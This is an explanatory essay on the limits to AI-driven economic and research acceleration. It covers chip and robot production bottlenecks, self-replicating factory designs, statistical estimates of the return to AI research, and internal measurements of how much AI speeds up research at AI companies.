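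A leading chip factory costs $10–25 billion and takes two to four years to build. It needs lithography machines that only ASML can make and that take 12 to 18 months to arrive. Each wafer spends months going through thousands of steps, and engineers usually need a year or two of trial runs to get enough working chips. AI could analyse defects faster, but only after the wafers were finished. Robots would help little because people already do only maintenance and repairs.

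In reply to a similar objection, Binder, posting as djbinder, argued that chips are too small a part of the economy's capital to limit growth much, and that a larger chip industry could compensate for long waits. The arithmetic supports this once growth is under way. If chip factories take two years to come into use and the economy grows by 0.59 a year, builders have to start about three times as many factories as the economy needs at its current size. This is affordable for an industry that uses a small share of total output.

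It is much less clear that the industry could get to that point quickly. More money would not immediately produce more lithography machines or experienced suppliers, and Binder acknowledges that one of the model's broader industries could hide a chip bottleneck. The engineer's growth figures are a guess and cover a much shorter period than Binder's, but the specific reasons behind them make the first few years of Binder's transition look optimistic. More efficient AI could ease the shortage by getting more work out of each chip.

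### Buyers and governments

Growth also depends on demand for the output, which Binder does not see as a near-term limit because giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical production. Companies and countries would also keep investing to avoid falling behind. If two equal economies could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would be more than twice the size of the second after two years.

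However, ten times today's production is only a little over three doublings. After that, continued growth would depend on new kinds of consumption, or on governments and companies competing for power. Competition could easily sustain investment for longer, especially if it involved weapons, but that is a political prediction that industrial statistics cannot support. Poorer countries would also need some way to pay for the goods.

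Binder expects regulation to slow the expansion without stopping it, because any country that allowed robot factories would soon become much richer than those that did not. This assumes that such a country could get everything it needed. Advanced chips depend on machines from a single company, so a few governments might be able to delay the expansion elsewhere by restricting exports, at least until other countries learned to make their own.

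Some jobs may also be hard to automate for technical reasons. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone else could move to that task. This argument works less well for tasks that take a long time to learn, such as repairing a lithography machine.

### What the calculation assumes about robots

Binder states that his growth rates assume robots and AI can already replace workers throughout industry. He also assumes that an AI worker needs about as much computing power as a human brain. If AI workers needed a thousand times more, he expects growth to be much slower, though not for long.

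Binder expects capable robots because AI able to do every remote job would already have the spatial reasoning and real-time control needed to operate machinery. He argues that the hardware is good enough. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century, and people have used remote-controlled manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. These examples show that machines can do skilled physical work under human control, but not that they would be cheap and reliable enough to work unattended in every mine, foundry and building site.

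The results are therefore an upper limit on growth under full automation with a given set of production methods, not a probability that such growth will happen. When Vasco Grilo reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), a podcast interview with Binder, he commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. Binder describes forecasts of slow growth as implicit predictions that full automation will not happen, and accepts that they may be right. Someone who gives full automation a 10% chance this century can accept every growth rate in Binder's tables and still expect the economy to grow slowly.

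## The engineering record: machines that copy themselves

Since the 1940s, engineers and mathematicians have worked on machines that build machines. Their designs and prototypes help show which parts of the replication loop already work and which still need people.

### Von Neumann's constructor

A machine might seem able to make only things simpler than itself, since a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it cuts. A machine that copied itself would also seem to need a complete description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on forever.

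John von Neumann found a way around this in lectures that appeared after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966). His design has four components:

- **A constructor** reads a coded description on a tape and builds the machine it describes from a supply of simple parts.
- **A copier** duplicates the tape without interpreting it.
- **A controller** runs the constructor and then the copier, puts the new tape into the new machine, and switches it on.
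- **The tape** describes the constructor, the copier and the controller, but not itself.

The machine avoids the endless regress by using the tape in two ways. The constructor follows it as instructions, and the copier treats it as a pattern to duplicate. Living cells use DNA similarly, reading it to make proteins and copying it separately when they divide. If someone adds the description of another useful machine to the tape, every copy can build that machine too.

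Von Neumann worked out the details on an imaginary grid of squares, each of which could be in one of 29 states. The machine and its tape would have filled about 200,000 squares, according to Taylor and Dorin's history *From Idea to Reality*. Nobody ran even a simplified version on a computer until Pesavento did in 1995 (*von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*).

Von Neumann's design proves that self-reproduction is logically possible, but not that anyone could build such a machine. The physical version assumes an unlimited supply of ready-made parts floating around, and von Neumann postponed the question of fuel and energy. He admitted that by assuming the parts he had "thrown half of the problem out the window", possibly the more important half. The machine also cannot repair itself when it wears out.

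### Closure and the last few per cent

The missing half of the problem is mostly closure, the share of its own parts, materials, energy and control that a machine system can make for itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a 1980 NASA summer study, treated closure as the central problem in designing a self-copying factory. It cited earlier work on space manufacturing in which factories could make 90–96% of what they needed. People would have to send the rest, which engineers call "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

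These parts weigh little but take a great deal of equipment to make. A factory that makes its own ball bearings needs precise grinding machines, which contain other special parts, which may require further machines. Freitas and Gilbreath point out that the list ends only if each part requires, on average, fewer than one new part to produce it. If a factory starts with 1,000 kinds of part and each requires $m$ new kinds on average, the total is

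$$1{,}000 \times (1 + m + m^2 + \dots) = \frac{1{,}000}{1-m}.$$

That is 2,000 kinds if $m$ is 0.5 and 10,000 if it is 0.9. If $m$ reaches 1, the list never ends. Computer chips are an extreme case because even a small output requires lithography machines, very pure chemicals and clean rooms.

Raw materials cause a similar problem. The NASA team calculated that a factory would have to process between 2 and 14 kilograms of lunar soil per kilogram of machinery to get 90% of the necessary materials. Getting all of them would take 45 kilograms for a design that used only 18 chemical elements, and almost 3,000 kilograms for machinery with the 84 elements that US industry uses.

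A system can grow without full closure as long as someone supplies the missing parts, but the supply has to grow as fast as the system. If robots use 1% of the world's output of some part and their number doubles every year, they will need all of it in less than seven years.

### Why no robot has to copy itself

Freitas and Gilbreath note that the human-run industrial economy already makes all its own kinds of machines. A lathe cannot make a furnace, but mines, steelworks, toolmakers, power stations and chip factories together make everything they contain. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) compares this to an ecosystem, in which each species depends on many others to survive and reproduce.

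On Earth, robots and AI could take over the work that people do in existing industry, including construction, maintenance and repair. This would avoid the need to fit a whole industrial economy into one small self-copying factory, but it would require robots that can do an enormous range of jobs.

### Two designs for the Moon

The NASA team had to solve the harder version because sending workers and equipment to the Moon is expensive. Its design starts with a 100-tonne "seed", which includes 22 tonnes of solar panels and their supports, 12 tonnes of paving robots and 4.4 tonnes of mining robots. The seed spends a year unpacking itself into a factory 120 metres across. It then uses about 1.7 megawatts of power to make 100 tonnes of its own components a year, enough for one copy.

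The team chose the mass and the one-year replication time as working assumptions, then checked whether plausible equipment would roughly fit them. It estimated the equipment's mass at 63 to 146 tonnes and its power demand at 0.5 to 11.5 megawatts. It thought complete closure was possible in principle, but that it might be cheaper to make 90–95% of the factory on the Moon and import the rest.

If each factory built one copy a year, there would be 512 factories after ten working years. If factories cooperated and put each new machine to work as soon as it was finished, their number would double about every eight months and exceed 12,000 in the same period. Even the slower expansion would need roughly 2,600 tonnes of imported parts at 95% closure.

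The team estimated that a full description of the factory would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a cheap memory card. But engineers still lack software that could run and repair such a factory unaided, and compact equipment that could make all its parts.

Metzger and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by starting with equipment that cannot replicate. In their plan, people land 12 tonnes of machinery on the Moon over about 20 years, and this grows to 156 tonnes and 60 humanoid robots. The first machines build cruder ones from local materials, and later generations become more sophisticated. Operators on Earth control the robots at first, and the lunar industry imports its chips until the fifth generation. Landing 41 tonnes instead could yield as much as 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 robots.

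The plan leaves the hardest steps for later. Robots must eventually build lithography machines on the Moon, and Metzger and colleagues expect this to become possible after another couple of decades of progress in robotics. Their estimate also leaves out the cost of developing the technology and of operating the robots from Earth.

### What engineers have built

Laboratory robots have assembled copies of themselves from ready-made parts. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes a 2002 course at Johns Hopkins University in which eight groups of students tried to design a robot that could build a working copy of itself. People supplied the components and operated the robots by remote control. At Cornell University in 2005, a robot made of four motorised cubes built a copy of itself in about two and a half minutes, but people made the cubes and placed them where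 the robot could reach them.

Such demonstrations depend heavily on what counts as a part. Von Neumann warned that choosing parts that are too large removes the problem by definition. The NASA team's example was a robot that reproduces by inserting a fuse into an otherwise complete robot. *Recent Developments in Self-Assembling Multi-Robot Systems* (Bray and Groß, 2023) reviews robots that engineers have built to join together into larger structures, but this does not produce new robots.

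RepRap printers, by contrast, make parts but do not assemble them. The engineer Adrian Bowyer started the project at the University of Bath in 2005 to develop a cheap 3D printer that could print much of itself. Not counting screws and other fasteners, early models made roughly half of their own parts, mostly plastic brackets and joints. People still had to supply the motors, electronics, metal rods, heated nozzle and plastic, and then assemble the printer. Counting parts makes the printer look closer to copying itself than it is, because the half it cannot make includes all the hard-to-make components, known as vitamin parts.

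Robots have helped build other robots for over four decades. Freitas and Zachary (1981) report that the Japanese company FANUC planned a factory in which robots would make robots and other equipment worth $70 million a year, with only 100 supervisors. Within five years, the company hoped to produce $300 million worth with 200 people, less than a tenth of the usual workforce. Freitas and Zachary expected cheaper robots to increase demand, which would lead to more automation and even cheaper robots.

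That feedback has been slow so far. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that the number of robotic arms made each year has recently been doubling only about every eight years, even though such arms help make other robots. People still build the factories, set up the production lines and do much of the work of making components. Buyers also have limited uses for arms that mostly repeat programmed movements. This history suggests that automating part of robot production is not enough for rapid growth, though it is weak evidence of what would happen if robots could do all the work.

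### Robots in late 2026

Five million industrial robots were in use at the end of 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). Factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025, 59% of them in China. The federation, an industry body, forecasts that installations will grow by about 7% a year, from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, with no sudden acceleration.

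Production of humanoid robots is growing much faster, but from a tiny base. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025 and output was doubling every six months. Counts for the first half of 2026 differ. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites two market research firms that put worldwide shipments at 19,100 and at more than 22,000, while a Chinese industry alliance counted over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites another Chinese industry report that put China's shipments above 40,000.

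Different definitions may explain part of the gap. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree, for instance, says it has made about 18,000 humanoids in total, not counting robots on wheels (Gasgoo, *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date*, 2026). Even the highest count is small compared with the number of ordinary industrial robots installed.

Unitree launched its small G1 humanoid in 2024 at about $16,000, roughly half of what Binder assumed for a robot body. But Binder also assumed that each robot would do the work of about four people, and the G1 cannot generally replace even one. Denain and Rivière wrote in April 2026 that most humanoids could not do much useful work and that customers bought them mainly for research or marketing.

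More recent reports differ on how ready humanoids are for routine use. The Chinese industry report in August said that humanoids had moved beyond small trials into routine use. The same week, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao Yifan, 2026) reported that leading manufacturers were putting robots to work on trial factory lines. In September, *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* (Li, 2026) said that companies could now build humanoids in large numbers, but had not yet shown that the robots worked reliably and cheaply enough to justify building so many.

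Robot shipments are a poor measure of progress towards replication because they don't show how long robots work without help or how often they break down. If a robot needs an hour of human attention for every ten hours it works, then once all the available human hours are used, growth requires more people or more reliable robots, however many robots the factories can make.

Poor reliability can slow adoption even when the basic technology works. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* describes a company whose robots worked well but still weren't everywhere six years later. The speaker's best guess is that the robots had to be made more reliable and easier to repair, people still had to maintain them, and profits were low.

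### Checking a forecast of robot production

In *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025), Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated how fast robot production could grow once robots could replace workers in many physical jobs. He started from the weight of the world's annual car production, about 90 million cars at 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms. If converted car factories were half as efficient at making 80-kilogram robots, they could produce roughly a billion a year, perhaps in less than five years. Without those factories, output would have to double every year for about 17 years to grow from 10,000 robots a year to a billion.

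Production so far is consistent with the slower path. Doubling every year from 10,000 robots in 2024 would give 40,000 in 2026. If shipments in the second half of 2026 match those in the first, the year's total will be between about 38,000 and 80,000, depending on which count is right. These figures do not test the faster path, which depends on robots becoming much more capable.

But the faster path looks very optimistic. To reach a billion within five years of 2026, production would have to grow about sevenfold every year. US tank production in the Second World War grew about 4.5-fold a year, according to Denain and Rivière.

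Weight is also a poor guide to what a factory can make. In a comment on Todd's estimate, a reader objected that a robot has more different motors and joints than a whole car. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, the precise gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. On Denain and Rivière's figures, the world makes about 17 million reducers of the main types a year. That would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids, even if no other industry used any. A billion humanoids would need 20 to 40 billion reducers, more than a thousand times the current annual output.

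Denain and Rivière consider what would happen if demand surged at the end of 2027. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. They think manufacturers could clearly produce 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5–10 million. That is at most a hundredth of Todd's billion, though several hundred times the output of 2025.

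Their estimate leaves out help from the robots themselves. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion 2–10 times as fast as past expansions. Reducers should also be easier to scale up than chips, since they don't require clean rooms and their tolerances are measured in micrometres instead of nanometres. Reducers are a good example of a vitamin part that could slow growth for several years without stopping it.

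### Living things

Fruit flies and rats show that fast replication is physically possible, and simpler organisms can replicate even faster. Some bacteria can divide every 20 minutes in good conditions. Duckweed, a small floating plant, can double in about two days using sunlight, air, water and dissolved minerals. Economists calculate that an automated economy would take months or years to double, far longer than either.

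Factories may not be able to match this. Organisms are made mostly of elements common in their surroundings, while industrial machines need many metals extracted from ore. The advantage depends on the environment, though. According to the NASA study's soil data, it would take about 1.7 tonnes of lunar soil to supply the carbon in one kilogram of human body.

Cells also make their parts at ordinary temperatures, using molecular machinery they already contain. Industry needs separate furnaces, presses and chip factories, which take a long time to build, and it has to transport materials between them.

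Organisms also cope with damage much better than machines do. Von Neumann calculated that a computer with 5,000 vacuum tubes could run for seven hours without an error only if each tube failed less than once in ten trillion operations. Engineers therefore designed computers to stop at the first fault so that someone could fix it. An organism keeps working despite many faults, bypasses the serious ones and repairs what it can. Von Neumann thought that an organism that had to find and correct every error would not run for a millisecond. Factories can tolerate more faults than his computers could, but they still rely on people to handle unexpected ones.

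## Statistical estimates: how much progress extra research effort buys

Improving AI software takes no new factories, so the engineering record has little bearing on how fast the research loop could run. That depends mainly on the return to research, which economists estimate by comparing past progress with past effort. If both have grown steadily, Jones's equation reduces the estimate to a single division:

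$$\text{return to research} = \frac{\text{growth rate of technology}}{\text{growth rate of research effort}}.$$

The best-known estimates come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared progress with research effort in computer chips, farming, medicine and the US economy as a whole. For the whole economy, they measured effort by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, which gives roughly the number of researchers the money could hire. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho report in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) that this number grew by 5.15% a year between 1948 and 2014, while productivity (output per unit of labour and capital) grew by 1.41%. Dividing productivity growth by the growth in research effort gives a return of 0.27. Bloom and colleagues got 0.32 with a slightly different method.

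The return for chips is much higher, about 5, because the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years while research effort doubled roughly every ten. The return for AI software could fall between those for chips and the whole economy, or outside that range.

### Why the estimates are shaky

Both growth rates are hard to measure. A narrow count of researchers misses help from other fields, and a broad one includes people who contributed nothing. Bloom and colleagues considered including artificial light, which has become far cheaper, but gave up because generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs came from too many kinds of research to count. Measures of progress can also disagree widely. One study estimates that Chinese productivity grew by 3.6% a year from 1978 to 2004, while another data set shows almost no growth.

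Other inputs, such as better equipment, often grow at the same time as the number of researchers. Erdil and colleagues found that US productivity and research effort had risen so closely together that the data could not rule out researchers having no effect. Assuming researchers did have an effect, the estimated return was about 0.25, with a standard error of 0.06. That assumption is easy to accept, but the evidence for it has to come from outside the data.

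Dividing growth rates also gives wrong answers when growth is not steady. If a team of constant size keeps improving a program, its effort has not grown, so dividing would give an infinite return. In Erdil and colleagues' study of the chess program Stockfish, the program's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests its developers ran grew by 23%, which suggests a return of 2.4. Fitting Jones's equation to the whole series gave them 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The first estimate is well above 1, the level at which fully automated research accelerates, but the second is probably below it. Even the second is a doubtful guide to what extra researchers could achieve, because it measures the return to extra tests, which need computers.

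### Estimates for AI and other software

Erdil and colleagues also estimated the return for four other kinds of software, using the number of people publishing papers on each as the measure of effort:

| Software | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Return to research (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 (0.8–2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 (0.5–3.7) |
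| Solvers for logic problems | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 (1.3–6.9) |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 (0.2–3.1) |

All four central estimates are above 1, but only the range for logic solvers lies entirely above 1, and the doubling time behind it is the least reliable. Erdil and colleagues inferred that doubling time from a statement that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware, then assumed that hardware doubled every two years. Each row uses a single average rate of progress, so the ranges also depend on what Erdil and colleagues assumed before looking at the data.

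Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded from similar evidence that the return for AI software is probably above 1. Their Forethought report, *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, is also the source of the earlier estimate of a six-month doubling time. In one of their examples, the computing power needed to run an image-recognition system of fixed accuracy fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017. They consider efficiency easier to measure than new abilities. For example, turning the language model GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT was progress, but it is hard to express as a saving in computing power.

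Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, applied the same method to language models and again got a central estimate of the return above 1, with a wide range. They then measured research effort by OpenAI's inputs since late 2022 instead of by the count of papers. OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computing about 3.7-fold. If computing accounts for two thirds of research costs, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Language models became about three times as efficient each year, so the return was roughly 0.95.

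That figure leaves out everything OpenAI learned from others. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses a technique from computer vision, for example. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI, so including it would raise the estimated return.

### How fast AI software is improving

The threefold rate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who fitted a statistical model to hundreds of past systems in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Most newer estimates are higher. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay Ho later wrote for Epoch AI, compares the estimates by method. Statistical models give 3 to 20 times a year, depending on the data and assumptions. Measuring how much less computing later systems used than earlier ones of similar ability gives about 10 to 16 times.

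Such comparisons can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, training efficiency would improve about 240 million times in a year. Ho's best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50.

Ho writes that an increase in progress from 3 to 10 times a year should raise the estimated return several-fold. The increase in the return is smaller, because the return is measured in doublings. With OpenAI's inputs unchanged, the return would rise from 0.95 to 2.

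Not all of this progress came from better algorithms. Ho thinks much of it came from better training data, including text written by other AI models. DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the training computing. That roughly thirtyfold saving leaves out the computing needed to train the larger model first, and copying a model does not produce a better one. The estimates above also leave out the billions of dollars AI companies spend on data.

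### Can researchers replace experiments?

AI systems doing research would need chips to run experiments as well as to think. In a loop that improves only software, the number of chips stays fixed, so a larger research workforce would have to share the same computing power.

Ho and Whitfill make a simple correction for this. If computing accounts for two thirds of research costs and the elasticity of substitution between people and computing is one, doubling the number of researchers without adding computing raises research effort by only 26% ($2^{1/3} \approx 1.26$). The correction divides every estimated return by three, which puts all their central estimates below 1.

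The correction would be much smaller if researchers could easily do without experiments, and larger if they could not. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out which is true using spending data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If companies use far more computing per employee when wages rise relative to computing prices, computing and labor must be good substitutes. In 27 yearly observations, a 1% rise in relative wages went with a 2.6% rise in computing per employee, an elasticity of substitution of 2.6. If substitution is that easy, a shortage of chips would not stop the loop.

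Whitfill and Wu then measured computing by the number of experiments it could support, assuming that a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the latest models. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.1, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The two results differ because they use different prices for computing, which took up a growing share of the companies' budgets. The first version uses the price of a calculation, which fell sharply relative to wages, so the companies seem to have replaced people with something cheaper. The second uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because models grew so quickly. The companies were therefore spending a growing share on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests they could not do without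 it.

Neither estimate is reliable. When Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently, the first elasticity dropped to 0.89, which would make computing a bottleneck after all. For the second estimate, they had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. Assuming the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed a lot.

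A bottleneck would also allow a large speed-up before it stopped the loop. Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, considers a formula with an elasticity of about 0.83, in which an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. With an elasticity of 0.3, and with thinking and experiments equally important at the start, the weak-link formula limits the speed-up to 1.35 times.

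### Gains that need larger training runs

The loop could also stall because better algorithms need larger training runs to be useful. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without some of the main innovations of the past decade. Most improved efficiency less than twofold. Together, they gave a 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM, an older design replaced by the transformer, which was one of the innovations tested. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so the innovations partly overlapped.

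The gap between the transformer and the LSTM widened as training runs grew, from about 8-fold at a low level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolation suggests that the switch to early transformers brought a gain of about 350-fold in a training run of the size typical of notable models in 2023. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the total improvement, measured in doublings, to this switch and to a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help more in larger runs.

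Suppose a company keeps the same transformer design and trains a larger model each year. Measured against an LSTM, its algorithms would seem to become 63% more efficient every year, even though they had not changed. An economist using that figure would credit the company's researchers with progress that came from buying more chips. If the company stopped adding chips, this part of the progress would stop too, however many researchers it had.

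The evidence for this effect is mixed. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues looked for it in data on past systems and left it out of their main model because it seemed negligible. Gundlach and colleagues ran controlled experiments, which are better suited to detecting it, but they had to extrapolate about a hundred-thousandfold from their largest LSTM runs. They did not test changes in training data or anything introduced after 2023. Ho also points out that AI improved in the year before his essay without much growth in training runs, and he thinks better data explains this more easily.

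### Ways around a shortage of chips

Cunningham and colleagues accept that past innovations favoured large training runs, but suggest that researchers looked for them because they expected to have more chips. With a fixed number of chips, AI researchers would look for improvements that work in small runs. Ho doubts that these are easy to find, since nobody has found them yet, even though university researchers have long had few chips and good reason to look. Cunningham and colleagues read Gundlach and colleagues' results as implying gains of about 1.5 times a year in small runs, compared with 2.5 times in much larger ones.

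Better algorithms can also let researchers run each experiment with less computing power, as Eth and Davidson argue, so the same chips can run more experiments. This works if the experiments stay the same size. But if they have to be nearly as large as the latest model, and companies use the efficiency gains to train a more capable model, each experiment will need as many chips as before.

AI researchers might also choose experiments more carefully, or learn to predict the results of large experiments from small ones. If an experiment a thousandth of the size is enough, the same chips can run a thousand times as many. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed advantage of this kind does not affect whether progress accelerates. To affect this, the AI would have to keep getting better at prediction. According to Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, many ideas look good in small runs and fail in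 large ones. Other ideas might look useless until models are large enough, and Ho suspects this would have been true of training GPT-2 to reason.

Past progress is a better reason to doubt that large experiments are a strict limit. Davidson notes that growth in computing has not increased the number of near-frontier experiments, because frontier models grew as well. Software still improved quickly, which is hard to explain if extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. But he also thinks each increase in computing may have made new easy discoveries available, and these would run out if the number of chips stayed fixed.

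### Experiments that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill think that further analysis of existing data would add little, and propose experiments instead:

- **Separate data from algorithms.** Researchers could train models with old and new algorithms on old and new data, to find out how much of the improvement came from each.
- **Vary computing budgets at random.** If teams with few chips found almost as many improvements as teams with many, computing would be a weaker bottleneck.
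- **Test small discoveries in large runs.** This would show how often an improvement found cheaply still works at full size.

The last experiment needs training runs that only a few companies can afford. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a much cheaper start: asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. The answers would be guesses, but managers already make decisions that depend on such guesses.

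### Which side of the threshold?

Using Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, the return to research under different assumptions would be:

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Return if computing grows with the number of researchers | Return if only the number of researchers grows |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (small training runs) | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 2 times (low end of Ho's range) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 times (2024 estimate) | 0.95 | 0.3 |
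| 10 times (Ho's best guess) | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 50 times (high end of Ho's range) | 3.4 | 1.1 |

The right-hand column applies to a software-only loop, but its figures are based on an assumed elasticity of substitution of one between researchers and computing. If researchers and computing were good substitutes, the left-hand column would be a better guide.

Cunningham and colleagues' September 2026 calculation is just as sensitive to its assumptions. They set the return at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. Using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests, they calculated that each extra point would have to raise research effort by 15% for acceleration to sustain itself. A productivity gain reported by Anthropic's engineers, which Cunningham and colleagues think is exaggerated, implies only 9%. But if algorithmic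 efficiency were growing 10-fold a year instead of threefold, and the calculation's other inputs were the same, the requirement would fall to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. The software loop is too close to the threshold for present data to show whether it is above or below it.

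## Measurements inside AI companies: how far AI speeds up AI research

AI companies know better than anyone how much of their research AI does and how quickly their models are improving. They publish only some of this information, and most published figures are for things that are easier to measure than research progress.

### Code written by AI

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its programming tool Claude Code in February 2025.

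The share of code that Claude writes is a poor measure of how much faster engineers work. If an engineer used to write 100 lines a day and now writes 20 while Claude writes 80, she produces no more code than before. She may have saved time, or spent it checking Claude's code.

Total code per engineer is a better measure. At Anthropic it stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose to eight times that level by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because counting lines ignores quality. Some of the extra code also does jobs that nobody would have paid a person to do. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them, but they were probably worth much less to Anthropic than four years of an engineer's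 time.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that eight times as much code still implies that researchers get more than twice as much done. Some METR colleagues disagree. A simple model shows how the gain depends on coding's share of research work and the usefulness of each line. The model sets the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work at one and holds the amount of other work constant. If coding is half of a researcher's work, eight times the code yields 2.8 times as much research ($\sqrt{8}$). If coding is a quarter of the work, the gain is 1.7-fold, or 1.4-fold if each line is also half as useful as before. Kwa assumes that the lines are as useful as they were before 2025. Anthropic reports that many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026.

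### What staff report

Asking researchers how much faster they work avoids the problem with counting lines of code. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would have without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude extras like the 800 fixes. The Mythos Preview system card, which Anthropic published alongside the model, also reported a roughly fourfold gain.

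Anthropic thinks the true gain in March was somewhat lower. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains that a literal fourfold gain would mean Anthropic valued AI as much as having its technical staff do all their work, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without it. Redwood Research considers a gain that large very unlikely.

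Staff may have answered a narrower question, such as how much faster they finish a typical piece of code. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and concluded that the company's staff survey was weak evidence. It criticised the small sample and the framing of the questions, and cited its own research showing that people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them.

### Tests of research tasks

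Tests with a fixed goal don't depend on anyone's impression. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

In a longer test, Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not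 carry over cleanly to full-size models.

Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed various Claude models the work up to each point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the person had made the better choice. Anthropic's best model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

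The rise in these percentages is more informative than their level, because Anthropic picked moments when the person had chosen badly. Beating those choices half the time does not make a model as good as a researcher. With only 129 moments, each percentage also has a sampling error of about four points. A judge from the same family of models might also give higher ratings to suggestions that resemble its own.

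Cunningham and colleagues note that recent models generally beat people who are given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but rarely solve complex debugging problems. In August 2026, Anthropic said that its most concrete tests were starting to saturate, so they no longer registered further improvement (Benzinga, 2026).

### Randomised trials

Randomized trials can show whether people work faster with AI. The best-known is METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. In 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers, who supplied 246 tasks from software projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when they could. The programmers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

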